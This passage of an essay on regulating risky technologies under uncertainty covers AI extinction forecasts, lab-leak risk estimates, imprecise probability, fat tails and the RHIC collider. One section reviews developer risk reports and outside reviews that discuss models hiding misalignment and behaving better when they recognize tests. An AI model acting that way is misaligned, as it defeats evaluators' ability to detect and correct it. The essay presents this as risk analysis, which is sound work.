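|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The typical expert's estimate was about eight times the typical superforecaster's, and estimates varied widely within each group. If the regulator used the experts' median as her *p*, it would be just below her lower threshold, but if she used their upper quartile, it would be far above.

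Months of debate barely changed anyone's estimate. Debate that long should bring people closer if they disagree because they have seen different evidence. In a follow-up study, the organizers found that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI. If so, another round of discussion among the same people would be unlikely to give the regulator a better estimate.

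If any group deserves more trust, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the superforecasters, because earlier research found that specialists predict worse than people with training in forecasting. Recent experience with AI gives some reason to doubt this. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

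These misses concern how fast AI improves, which bears mainly on the first step in Carlsmith's chain. Raising that step's probability from 65% to 100% lifts the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The remaining doubt is about whether powerful systems would seek power and whether people could stop them. Fast progress may also make those later steps more likely, because it leaves less time to learn from small accidents, but Todd's scores do not measure this effect.

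Surveys reach many more people than tournaments do, but usually require much less work from each person. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer an earlier or later version of this survey, and that averaging many guesses does not remove a bias most of the guessers share.

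Neither of the newer surveys gives a probability for the disaster in the regulator's table. The 2026 panel of 272 experts used a low threshold for catastrophe, and the University College London survey asked researchers about their worries. Kauk's 10% came from language models. These models learn from text that people have written, including many arguments about this number, so their answer probably repeats human estimates and should not count as separate evidence.

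### Accident records

Biologists have a record of laboratory accidents, which AI forecasters lack, but they also disagree about the risk. In 2012 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014).

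Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the record of high-containment laboratories in the United States, which had four worker infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. In models of influenza outbreaks, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off global spread. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic in a given year. After allowing for how many people such a virus might infect and kill, they estimated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

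Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that this research should cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. The two estimates of the yearly risk differ by a factor of at least three million.

Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how well the general record applies to one particular laboratory. Fouchier thought it was a poor guide to his, partly because the recorded infections did not involve influenza. His staff were vaccinated and worked with sealed cabinets and extra protective equipment, and the laboratory had antiviral drugs and quarantine plans ready. He counted each precaution as a further reduction in the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the reductions were as large as he assumed, because there was little data on most of the precautions.

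Multiplying risk reductions, like multiplying the failure rates of layers in the Swiss cheese model, works only if the precautions fail independently. In that case, five precautions that each cut a risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of 100,000. But a worker who breaks a rule and is afraid to report it may defeat the protective equipment, the drugs and the quarantine together. Nobody can check the combined figure against experience either, because a laboratory that had run for a century without causing a pandemic would be consistent with both estimates.

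A regulator who found Fouchier persuasive would still have to allow for the chance that his calculation was wrong. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that he is right and assigns the remaining 0.1% to the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby being right. Her estimate of the yearly risk is then about one in ten million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.1% chance that he is wrong.

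### What the developers report

AI companies know more about their own systems than outside forecasters do, and some now publish assessments of the danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this threat at much greater length, and also covers the automation of AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

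Anthropic's argument is a series of claims somewhat like Carlsmith's chain, with words in place of numbers. Its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities. They are "very unlikely" to have undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive, meaning goals or tendencies at odds with what their developers intend. If they did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists reasons it might be mistaken, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

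METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. This matters to a regulator concerned with the next few years, because if the risk is low due to limited capability, each more capable model weakens the assurance, and Anthropic's methods might not detect the higher risk.

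METR was also less independent than an aircraft inspector. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a later and deeper study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A government reading the public version therefore cannot check most of what led to the conclusion.

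In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, in its original review, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

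Even a perfectly honest report of this kind would not give the regulator her *p*. A risk described as "low" might be 0.1% or 5%, and she would choose different policies at those two figures. The reports also cover particular models at a particular date, whereas she has to decide about a technology that will keep changing.

### Whether such numbers should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think governments should not use probabilities of AI extinction at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

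1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, to a reliable theory or to a good record of personal judgment.
3. There are no past cases similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. There is no theory from which to calculate it.
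5. No record of judgment on other questions shows that someone can judge this one.
6. Governments therefore should not base restrictions on these probabilities.

The argument for the third and fourth premises uses a comparison with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate reasonably well how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

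The fifth premise rests partly on a calculation about two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million. Her error could be disastrous for policy, but it would almost never show up in her record, because very unlikely events make up a small share of the questions and almost none of them happen. Telling reliably which forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

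Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also mention reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict what others may do.

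Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, disputes the first premise. Reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many existing laws, so the principle would rule out much of current regulation along with any new rules on AI. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. Tokson does not think regulation is always justified, since the benefits of AI might outweigh the harms, but argues that agencies must weigh the two even when the harms are uncertain.

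Tokson also disputes the third premise. Extinction by AI is unprecedented, but its parts have precedents. AI already exceeds people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have often wiped out less capable ones. One can estimate the probability of each part and multiply, but this is the chain of steps again, and the result is sensitive to every input. These precedents seem to make a probability of one in a million hard to defend, but I doubt anyone could use them to tell 2% from 5%, as the regulator needs to do.

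Tokson relies partly on expert authority, writing that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equivalent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a slim majority did so, and only for one wording of the question. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since concern among a large minority of the people who know the technology best is a reason to look into a danger.

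An early commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a gap in the sixth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event and needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject. If nobody can say whether *p* is 1% or 20%, the regulator has no more reason to act as though it were 1% than as though it were 20%. Their criticism of the numbers is mostly convincing, but it does not show that she should choose release. That conclusion also requires the view that restrictions carry a special burden of proof, which people who fear an irreversible disaster more than an unnecessary rule will not share.

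### The risk if the policy is not adopted

Most published estimates give the probability of a catastrophe all things considered, but a regulator needs to know the probability under each policy she could choose. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories* that these conditional probabilities may be more relevant to choosing a safety strategy.

Carlsmith's figure for the fourth step already allows for governments and companies responding to early accidents. An official who reads the resulting 5% as the risk of doing nothing, and so decides that regulation is unnecessary, is treating the expected effect of regulation as a reason not to regulate. The moderate optimist's 6.25% likewise includes a 50% chance that humanity bans the dangerous research. With the other probabilities unchanged, the risk is 12.5% without a ban and zero with a ban that works.

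Some dangers have a natural baseline. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then ask how much a deflection program would lower that chance. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because AI would not exist without human activity. It is also hard to imagine companies improving their systems without trying to control them, since customers want products that follow instructions.

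A policy can also fail and leave things worse. Cappelen and colleagues think that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the total danger, because the United States and China would carry on. Grossi worries that a ban could cut off research funding and then break down. Powerful AI would then arrive anyway, and people would understand it less well than if they had kept working on it.

On the moderate optimist's numbers, whether trying for a ban reduces the danger depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a failed attempt lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 20%. The risk of destruction is 12.5% if nobody tries for a ban. An attempt with an even chance of success lowers the risk to 10%, but one with a one-in-ten chance raises it to 18%. Trying reduces the risk only if the chance of success is above 37.5%. Estimating that chance requires judgment about diplomacy and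 enforcement, on which an AI expert may have no special knowledge.

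## Whether every policy choice implies a probability

Some economists and lawyers think a regulator cannot avoid using a probability when she chooses a policy, even if she finds none of the published estimates convincing. They argue that whichever policy she picks, she acts as though she had assigned the danger a probability, so she should state that probability and try to get it right. On this view, unknown probabilities do not call for special methods, and the regulator should solve her decision tree with the best estimate she can get.

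### The case against deep uncertainty

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Kay recounts in *Radical Uncertainty* that by the 1960s Friedman was arguing that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. In Phillips-Robins's example, New Yorkers say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work. They would surely refuse to do so if they thought the chance was more than negligible.

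Supporters of this view also argue that people who ignore the rules of probability expose themselves to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. She has spent $1.02 and will collect exactly $1. If she were only 40% confident each way, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would owe him $1. She avoids both losses only if her two figures add up to 100%. More generally, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any betting odds that break the rules of probability, but not against odds that obey them, provided that the rules and the allowable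 bets are specified carefully (the same entry discusses the details).

Phillips-Robins argues that a regulator cannot decline to bet, as a gambler can, because doing nothing is also a policy, and concludes that deep uncertainty is an "incoherent concept" in practical policymaking. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) gives several examples of such forced choices. In one, the EPA must set a limit for arsenic in drinking water, although nobody knows how harmful arsenic is at low doses and a study large enough to find out is not feasible.

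Phillips-Robins adds that if policymakers choose wrongly, reality will make a book against them. This comparison goes too far, because a Dutch book loses money however things turn out, while a regulator who releases a technology loses only if it is hazardous. She could have consistent probabilities and still choose badly. The Dutch book argument shows what is wrong with giving 40% to "hazardous" and 40% to "benign", but it gives her no reason to prefer 5% to 50% and does not show that she needs a number at all.

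### Refusing both sides of a bet

The Dutch book argument assumes that for any question there is a price at which a rational person would take either side of a bet. Kay thinks this is false. He says rational people do not bet on most things, and often the sensible answer is "I don't know". He doesn't know or care which horse will win a particular race, so he doesn't bet on it, and no bookmaker will profit from his ignorance. He also warns that anyone who offers you a bet probably knows more about it than you do.

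A cautious person can also set different prices for buying and selling a bet. She might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the technology is hazardous, but refuse to sell one for less than 80 cents. A bookmaker who bought a ticket from her at 80 cents and sold it back to her at 10 would lose 70 cents.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%, and she knows she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Together they make $5 whatever the weather. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them, because the first is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60% and the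 second if it is above 40%. The person with the wide range may consider each bet optional, refuse both and give up a certain $5.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people without precise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. For example, they can plan for both bets at once, since every probability in the range favors taking both over taking neither. This works for a person who knows that both bets are coming, but it will be harder for a government in which separate agencies rule on related technologies years apart.

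### What an observer can infer from a choice

The regulator in the invented example must choose, but her choice does not imply a single probability. If she maximizes expected value and picks staged release, an observer can infer only that her *p* lies between 3.1% and 53.8%. Similarly, the subway passenger's trip to work shows only that her estimate is below whatever chance would keep her at home. Her estimate might be one in a million or one in a billion.

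Further choices narrow the range. Suppose she could buy better monitors that cut the loss from a hazardous technology under staged release from 60 to 30. At a price of 1 unit, they are worth buying if 30*p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 3.3%. If she chooses staged release and turns the monitors down, her *p* must be between 3.1% and 3.3%. If the monitors cost only half a unit and she still turns them down, no value of *p* fits both decisions, because refusing them makes sense only below 1.7% and staged release only above 3.1%. Friedman's argument is most useful for exposing inconsistent decisions like these, which it can do even when nobody knows the true probability.

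The observer also has to know how the regulator values the outcomes. If the loss under staged release were 600 instead of 60, for example, the same choice would imply a *p* between 7.0% and 10.4%. The observer must also know that she maximizes expected value. A moratorium might mean that she puts *p* above 53.8%, or that she follows maximin, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, she would impose the moratorium even if every expert put the danger at 1%.

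### Ellsberg's urn

In both cases, at least one probability fits the regulator's single choice. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a pair of choices that no probability fits. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you choose first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
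|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose bet 1, which has a known one-in-three chance of winning, and bet 4, which has a known two-in-three chance. An expected-value maximizer who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must think red more likely than black:

P(red) > P(black)

If she also prefers bet 4 to bet 3, then:

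P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides implies that black is more likely than red, which contradicts her first choice. Ellsberg concluded that such people cannot be described as acting as if they maximized expected value "in terms of any probabilities whatever".

Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an extra $100 if the ball is yellow. Under the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage, a prize that both options share should not affect the choice between them. The usual choices violate this principle, but they may not be simple mistakes. Ellsberg reported that after he explained the conflict, some sophisticated people, including Savage, stuck to their choices.

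The evidence that people generally dislike unknown odds is weaker than the urn's fame suggests. Weisbach describes Stefan Trautmann's review of the experiments. When researchers gave the same people two versions of the test, only about 12% avoided unknown odds, and more than 60% chose almost at random. The effect disappeared when participants had no reason to fear that others would judge them. For unlikely events and for losses, people sometimes preferred the unknown odds. The catastrophes at issue here are losses, and many forecasters think them unlikely, so the urn is a poor guide to public attitudes toward them. Still, Friedman's claim covered everyone, so a reasonable minority who avoid unknown odds is enough to refute it.

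Whether officials should share this dislike is a separate question. Weisbach asks whether citizens might be better off if the people deciding for them followed the usual rules of rationality.

### Using a set of probabilities

*Imprecise probability* can represent the beliefs of someone who chooses bets 1 and 4. She has a set of probabilities for each event instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. For Ellsberg's urn, the members all give red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds.

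A set of probabilities can also show how much evidence supports an opinion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses may say the chance of heads is 50%, and so may someone who knows nothing about the coin they are judging. With imprecise probabilities, the first person still says 50%, but the second gives the whole range from 0% to 100%. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their method already captures the difference, because the next toss will barely change the first person's estimate but may change the second's a lot. They are right, but assigning 50% to both a familiar and an unfamiliar coin still gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar one.

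If no threshold falls inside the regulator's range, every member of her imaginary committee recommends the same policy. If the range is 1% to 20%, some recommend release and others staged release, but she can rule out the moratorium. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks break-even analysis can often deal with it. Under pure uncertainty, where *p* could be anything from 0% to 100%, each of the three policies is best for some values of *p*, so the thresholds don't rule any of them out.

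An old suggestion for such cases is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. That makes *p* 50%, and staged release is slightly better than the moratorium. But if the regulator divides "hazardous" into "hazardous through accident" and "hazardous through misuse", she has three possibilities, so the chance of hazard rises to 67% and she imposes the moratorium. Sunstein considers the suggestion essentially arbitrary.

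When the committee disagrees, the regulator needs another rule. Suppose her range of probabilities is 1% to 60%. A cautious rule, *maxmin expected utility*, ranks policies by their lowest expected value in that range, and a bold rule ranks them by their highest.

| Policy | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release | −560 | 89 |
| Staged release | −8 | 68.7 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 |

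The cautious rule selects the moratorium and the bold rule selects release. She could instead use the middle of the range, about 30%, which selects staged release. Elga objects that this brings back the precise number she said she did not have. The middle also depends on the scale. For a range of 0.01% to 10%, averaging the two figures gives about 5%, which supports staged release. Counting in multiples, as one might when experts differ by factors of ten, gives about 0.3%, which supports release.

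### Numbers nobody would act on

The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would consider acting on it. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, likewise think that probabilities extracted "by brute force" lack any credible basis. Without probabilities, they consider it "equally rational" to choose by the worst outcomes alone or by the best alone. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2015) adds that an agency might even flip a coin, and that courts should defer to such a decision. Weisbach discusses one of Vermeule's cases, in which the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether a lizard was threatened after critics had discredited the only method of counting it.

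Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers will rely on some estimate anyway, so they should respond to poor estimates by making better ones. Precautionary rules of thumb are open to the same psychological biases, and officials who know about those biases can work systematically and revise their figures as they learn. This is good advice when people can check their estimates against outcomes, as weather forecasters can the next day. People estimating the risk of extinction get no such feedback, and months of debate in the forecasting tournament hardly changed their estimates.

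Kay and his co-author Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, want people to reason with narratives instead. Kay recommends choosing a realistic story of how things will go, asking what might derail it, and making the plan robust enough to survive. In a book published just as the coronavirus was spreading, he and King wrote that we must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. Yet Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. The warning was right, and a government could have acted on it without a probability for Wuhan. But "we must expect" is a rough judgment of probability, and a treasury deciding how many hospital beds to keep empty would need to know roughly how often to expect an epidemic.

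A precise number can also hide disagreement. Suppose every member of one panel puts the chance of hazard at 10%, while half of another panel say 1% and half say 19%. Both panels average 10%, which supports staged release. A minister who sees only the average will not learn that half of the second panel would release the technology to everyone.

Averages can also mislead about combinations of risks. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a one-in-three chance of failing and the other gives each a two-in-three chance. An official who averages these probabilities and then multiplies gets a 25% chance that both safeguards fail. But the experts' own probabilities that both fail average about 28%.

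Someone who believes in precise probabilities can publish the individual estimates along with the average, which would fix much of this. She still has to decide how much weight each expert deserves, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about the weights.

### What each view would mean for policy

If Phillips-Robins is right, agencies should quantify even the risks they now leave out, as the proposed change to Circular A-4 would require. Precautionary principles that apply only when probabilities are unknown would never apply. A minister who wanted a moratorium on the invented technology would have to argue that *p* is above 53.8% or that the values in the table are wrong, not just that nobody knows the probability.

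If the critics are right, an agency can reasonably decline to state a single probability. It would publish a range of probabilities, rule out any policy that is not best at some point in that range, and choose among the rest according to how cautious the legislature wants it to be. Courts would not overturn the decision merely because it lacked a single probability. But officials could pick whichever decision rule gives the answer they already wanted. Officials who must state a probability have similar freedom when the plausible estimates lie close to a decision threshold.

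The two approaches lead to the same choice when the whole range supports one policy, as it does from 5% to 50%. With a range of 1% to 60%, an official who uses the middle of the range chooses staged release, with an expected value of about 30. An official who follows the cautious rule imposes a moratorium and gives up those 30 units, because staged release has an expected loss of 8 at the top of the range.

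## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Agreeing on a probability settles little if people still disagree about the size of the worst loss. The regulator's table puts the harm from releasing a hazardous technology at 1,000 units. If that loss is L instead, release has an expected value of 100 − (100 + L)p, and staged release beats it when:

p > 30 / (L − 30)

| Loss from releasing a hazardous technology (L) | Staged release beats release when p is above |
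|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% (about 1 in 33,000) |

Multiplying the loss by ten divides the threshold by about ten. At L = 1,000,000, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI (0.38%) and the AI experts' (3%) are both high enough to rule out immediate release, so the regulator no longer needs to know which group is right, though she still has to establish whether the loss is a thousand units or a million.

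A larger loss can rule out staged release too. Suppose the monitors miss one hazard in a hundred, and society loses the full million when they do. Staged release of a hazardous technology then has an expected loss of about 10,000, and the moratorium becomes the best policy once *p* exceeds 0.7%, instead of 53.8%.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

An expected-value calculation should include disasters of every size. For some quantities, the extremes barely affect the total. Human height, for example, roughly follows a normal distribution, in which most people are near the average and nobody is twice as tall. Other quantities have *fat tails*, meaning that values become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Phillips-Robins gives the example of the American stock market, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while a normal distribution with the same average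 and spread would predict a largest rise of about 16%. Pandemics also have fat tails, and the worst few account for most of the deaths.

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and each loss ten times larger is a fifth as likely.

| Loss | Probability | Loss × probability | Total so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 40 | 70 |
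| 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 80 | 150 |

Each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the expected loss grows without limit as the table gets longer. If each loss were a twentieth as likely as the one before it, each row would add half as much as the previous row, and the expected loss would never pass 20.

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate change might resemble the first case. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he very roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C, and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, if governments phased in remedies only gradually. His general result, the *dismal theorem*, rests on two assumptions. The first is that people have so little experience of extreme outcomes that their probabilities still have a fat tail even after they learn all they can from the data. The second is that welfare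 falls without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Under these assumptions, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is infinite, because that unit would be worth so much in the worst cases. Benefit-cost analysis would then favor giving up nearly all of today's income to guard against catastrophe.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, worked out a simpler version that shows when this happens. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a number α for *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When α is above 1 and consumption *c* is close to zero, welfare is roughly proportional to −c^(1−α). The probability density of ending up at *c* is roughly proportional to c^k, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite only if:

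k + 2 > α

With α = 3.5 and k = 1, each halving of consumption makes outcomes 5.7 times as bad but only four times less likely, so the total is infinite. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, each halving makes outcomes 2.8 times as bad and 5.7 times less likely, so the total is finite. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to produce the dismal result.

Nordhaus also thought the assumption about values was unrealistic. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If welfare falls without limit, people should pay even when the chance of impact is one in 10 to the millionth power, and no society behaves like that. He added that the theorem doesn't show what any policy would achieve. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies. He also looked at historical records of economic collapse and found no tail fat enough for the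 theorem to apply. That evidence is reassuring about depressions and wars, but we can't learn much from it about the events that worried Weitzman, which have never happened.

The obvious fix is to limit the loss. Weitzman did this himself by setting a figure for how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of civilization ending, and he acknowledged that the analysis then depends critically on that figure. In the example above, if the worst possible loss is 1,000, release has an expected value of 89 and is better than staged release. If the table continues to a million, release has an expected value of about −51 and staged release is much better. Two analysts who agree on every probability in the table can therefore recommend different policies if they end it at different rows.

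### Fanaticism

A tiny probability of a very large loss can determine a decision even when every possible loss is finite. Phillips-Robins imagines an official who can fund either a clean-air program that will very probably save a few thousand lives or research with a minute chance of preventing extinction by bioterrorism. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero. Letting tiny chances of vast stakes decide a choice this way is called *fanaticism*. It seems to imply that anyone could stop a project by suggesting that it might end the world, a problem known as *Pascal's mugging*.

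Most people want to reject this conclusion, but there is a stepwise argument for accepting it:

1. Saving a million lives with a probability of 99.999% is better than saving one life for certain.
2. In general, it is worth accepting a very slightly lower chance of success if the number of lives saved rises enough.
3. Repeating the trade many times makes the chance of success as small as one likes.
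4. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.
5. So a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives is better than saving one life for certain.

If each trade multiplies the chance of success by 0.99999, it takes about 69,000 trades to bring the chance down to a half and 1.4 million to bring it down to one in a million. Anyone who rejects the conclusion but accepts the fourth premise has to refuse some trade, even though that trade barely lowers the chance of success and offers a far larger benefit. A ceiling on how good an outcome can be would justify refusing, because eventually no benefit would be large enough to make up for the lower chance. But then saving another billion lives hardly matters when the outcome is already close to the ceiling.

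A *Bayesian* reply accepts expected value and questions the probabilities. Before looking at a proposal, an official has some idea of what proposals of that kind usually achieve. The more extravagant and uncertain the new estimate, the more weight she should put on this earlier knowledge, called a *prior*. Suppose programs of some kind save no lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and any new estimate has a standard error as large as the estimate itself. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives:

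expected lives saved = claim × 10² / (10² + claim²)

When a proposal's supporters claim it will save 10 lives, a decision maker should expect it to save 5. When they claim 1,000, she should expect about 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim makes the proposal less attractive, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by claiming higher stakes.

The example depends on the normal prior, which gives enormous effects almost no probability. With a fat-tailed prior, the official would discount large claims much less. Past pandemics suggest that fat tails are sometimes the right assumption.

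*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a different reply for AI, arguing that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is true of the total risk. But one rule in one country might reduce that total by only one part in a million, and the case for the rule would still rest on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

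In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a *strangelet*, a clump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. Under the worst assumptions, a strangelet would absorb the nuclei around it until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 meters across.

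*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists five conditions for a collider to cause a strangelet disaster. Strange matter must be stable, strangelets must have a stable form with a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make one. That strangelet must then survive being slowed down by ordinary matter and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

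They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. Two teams used facts like this to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. One team's main bound was 1 in 50 million. The other team's bounds ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were. Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's population. A risk of 1 in 50 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 to 60,000. In the first version of its report, the second team had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but the government had already authorized the experiments, partly on the basis of the original report.

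The judge and law professor Richard Posner put the collider through a benefit-cost analysis in his book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, sets out the arithmetic:

- The collider costs $1.7 billion and brings benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. After discounting at 3% a year, the net benefit is about $400 million.
- The end of the world costs $600 trillion, which is 12 billion lives (everyone alive at the time, doubled to allow for future people) at $50,000 each.
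- With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, the discounted expected loss over ten years is about $500 million.
- The collider therefore has a net value of about −$100 million, and the government should not build it.

Parson shows how easily this result changes. If the yearly risk is 1 in 500 million, the expected loss is only $10 million and the collider's benefits exceed its costs. A more conventional value of life would make the end of the world 40 to 100 times as costly, and at Posner's probability the collider's costs would then exceed its benefits by tens of billions of dollars. Posner valued each life at $50,000 because he thought people value their lives a hundredth as much when the chance of death is below one in a million. Elsewhere in his book, this leads to the odd result that an asteroid that kills everyone costs $600 trillion, while a likelier one that kills 1.5 billion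 people costs $3 quadrillion.

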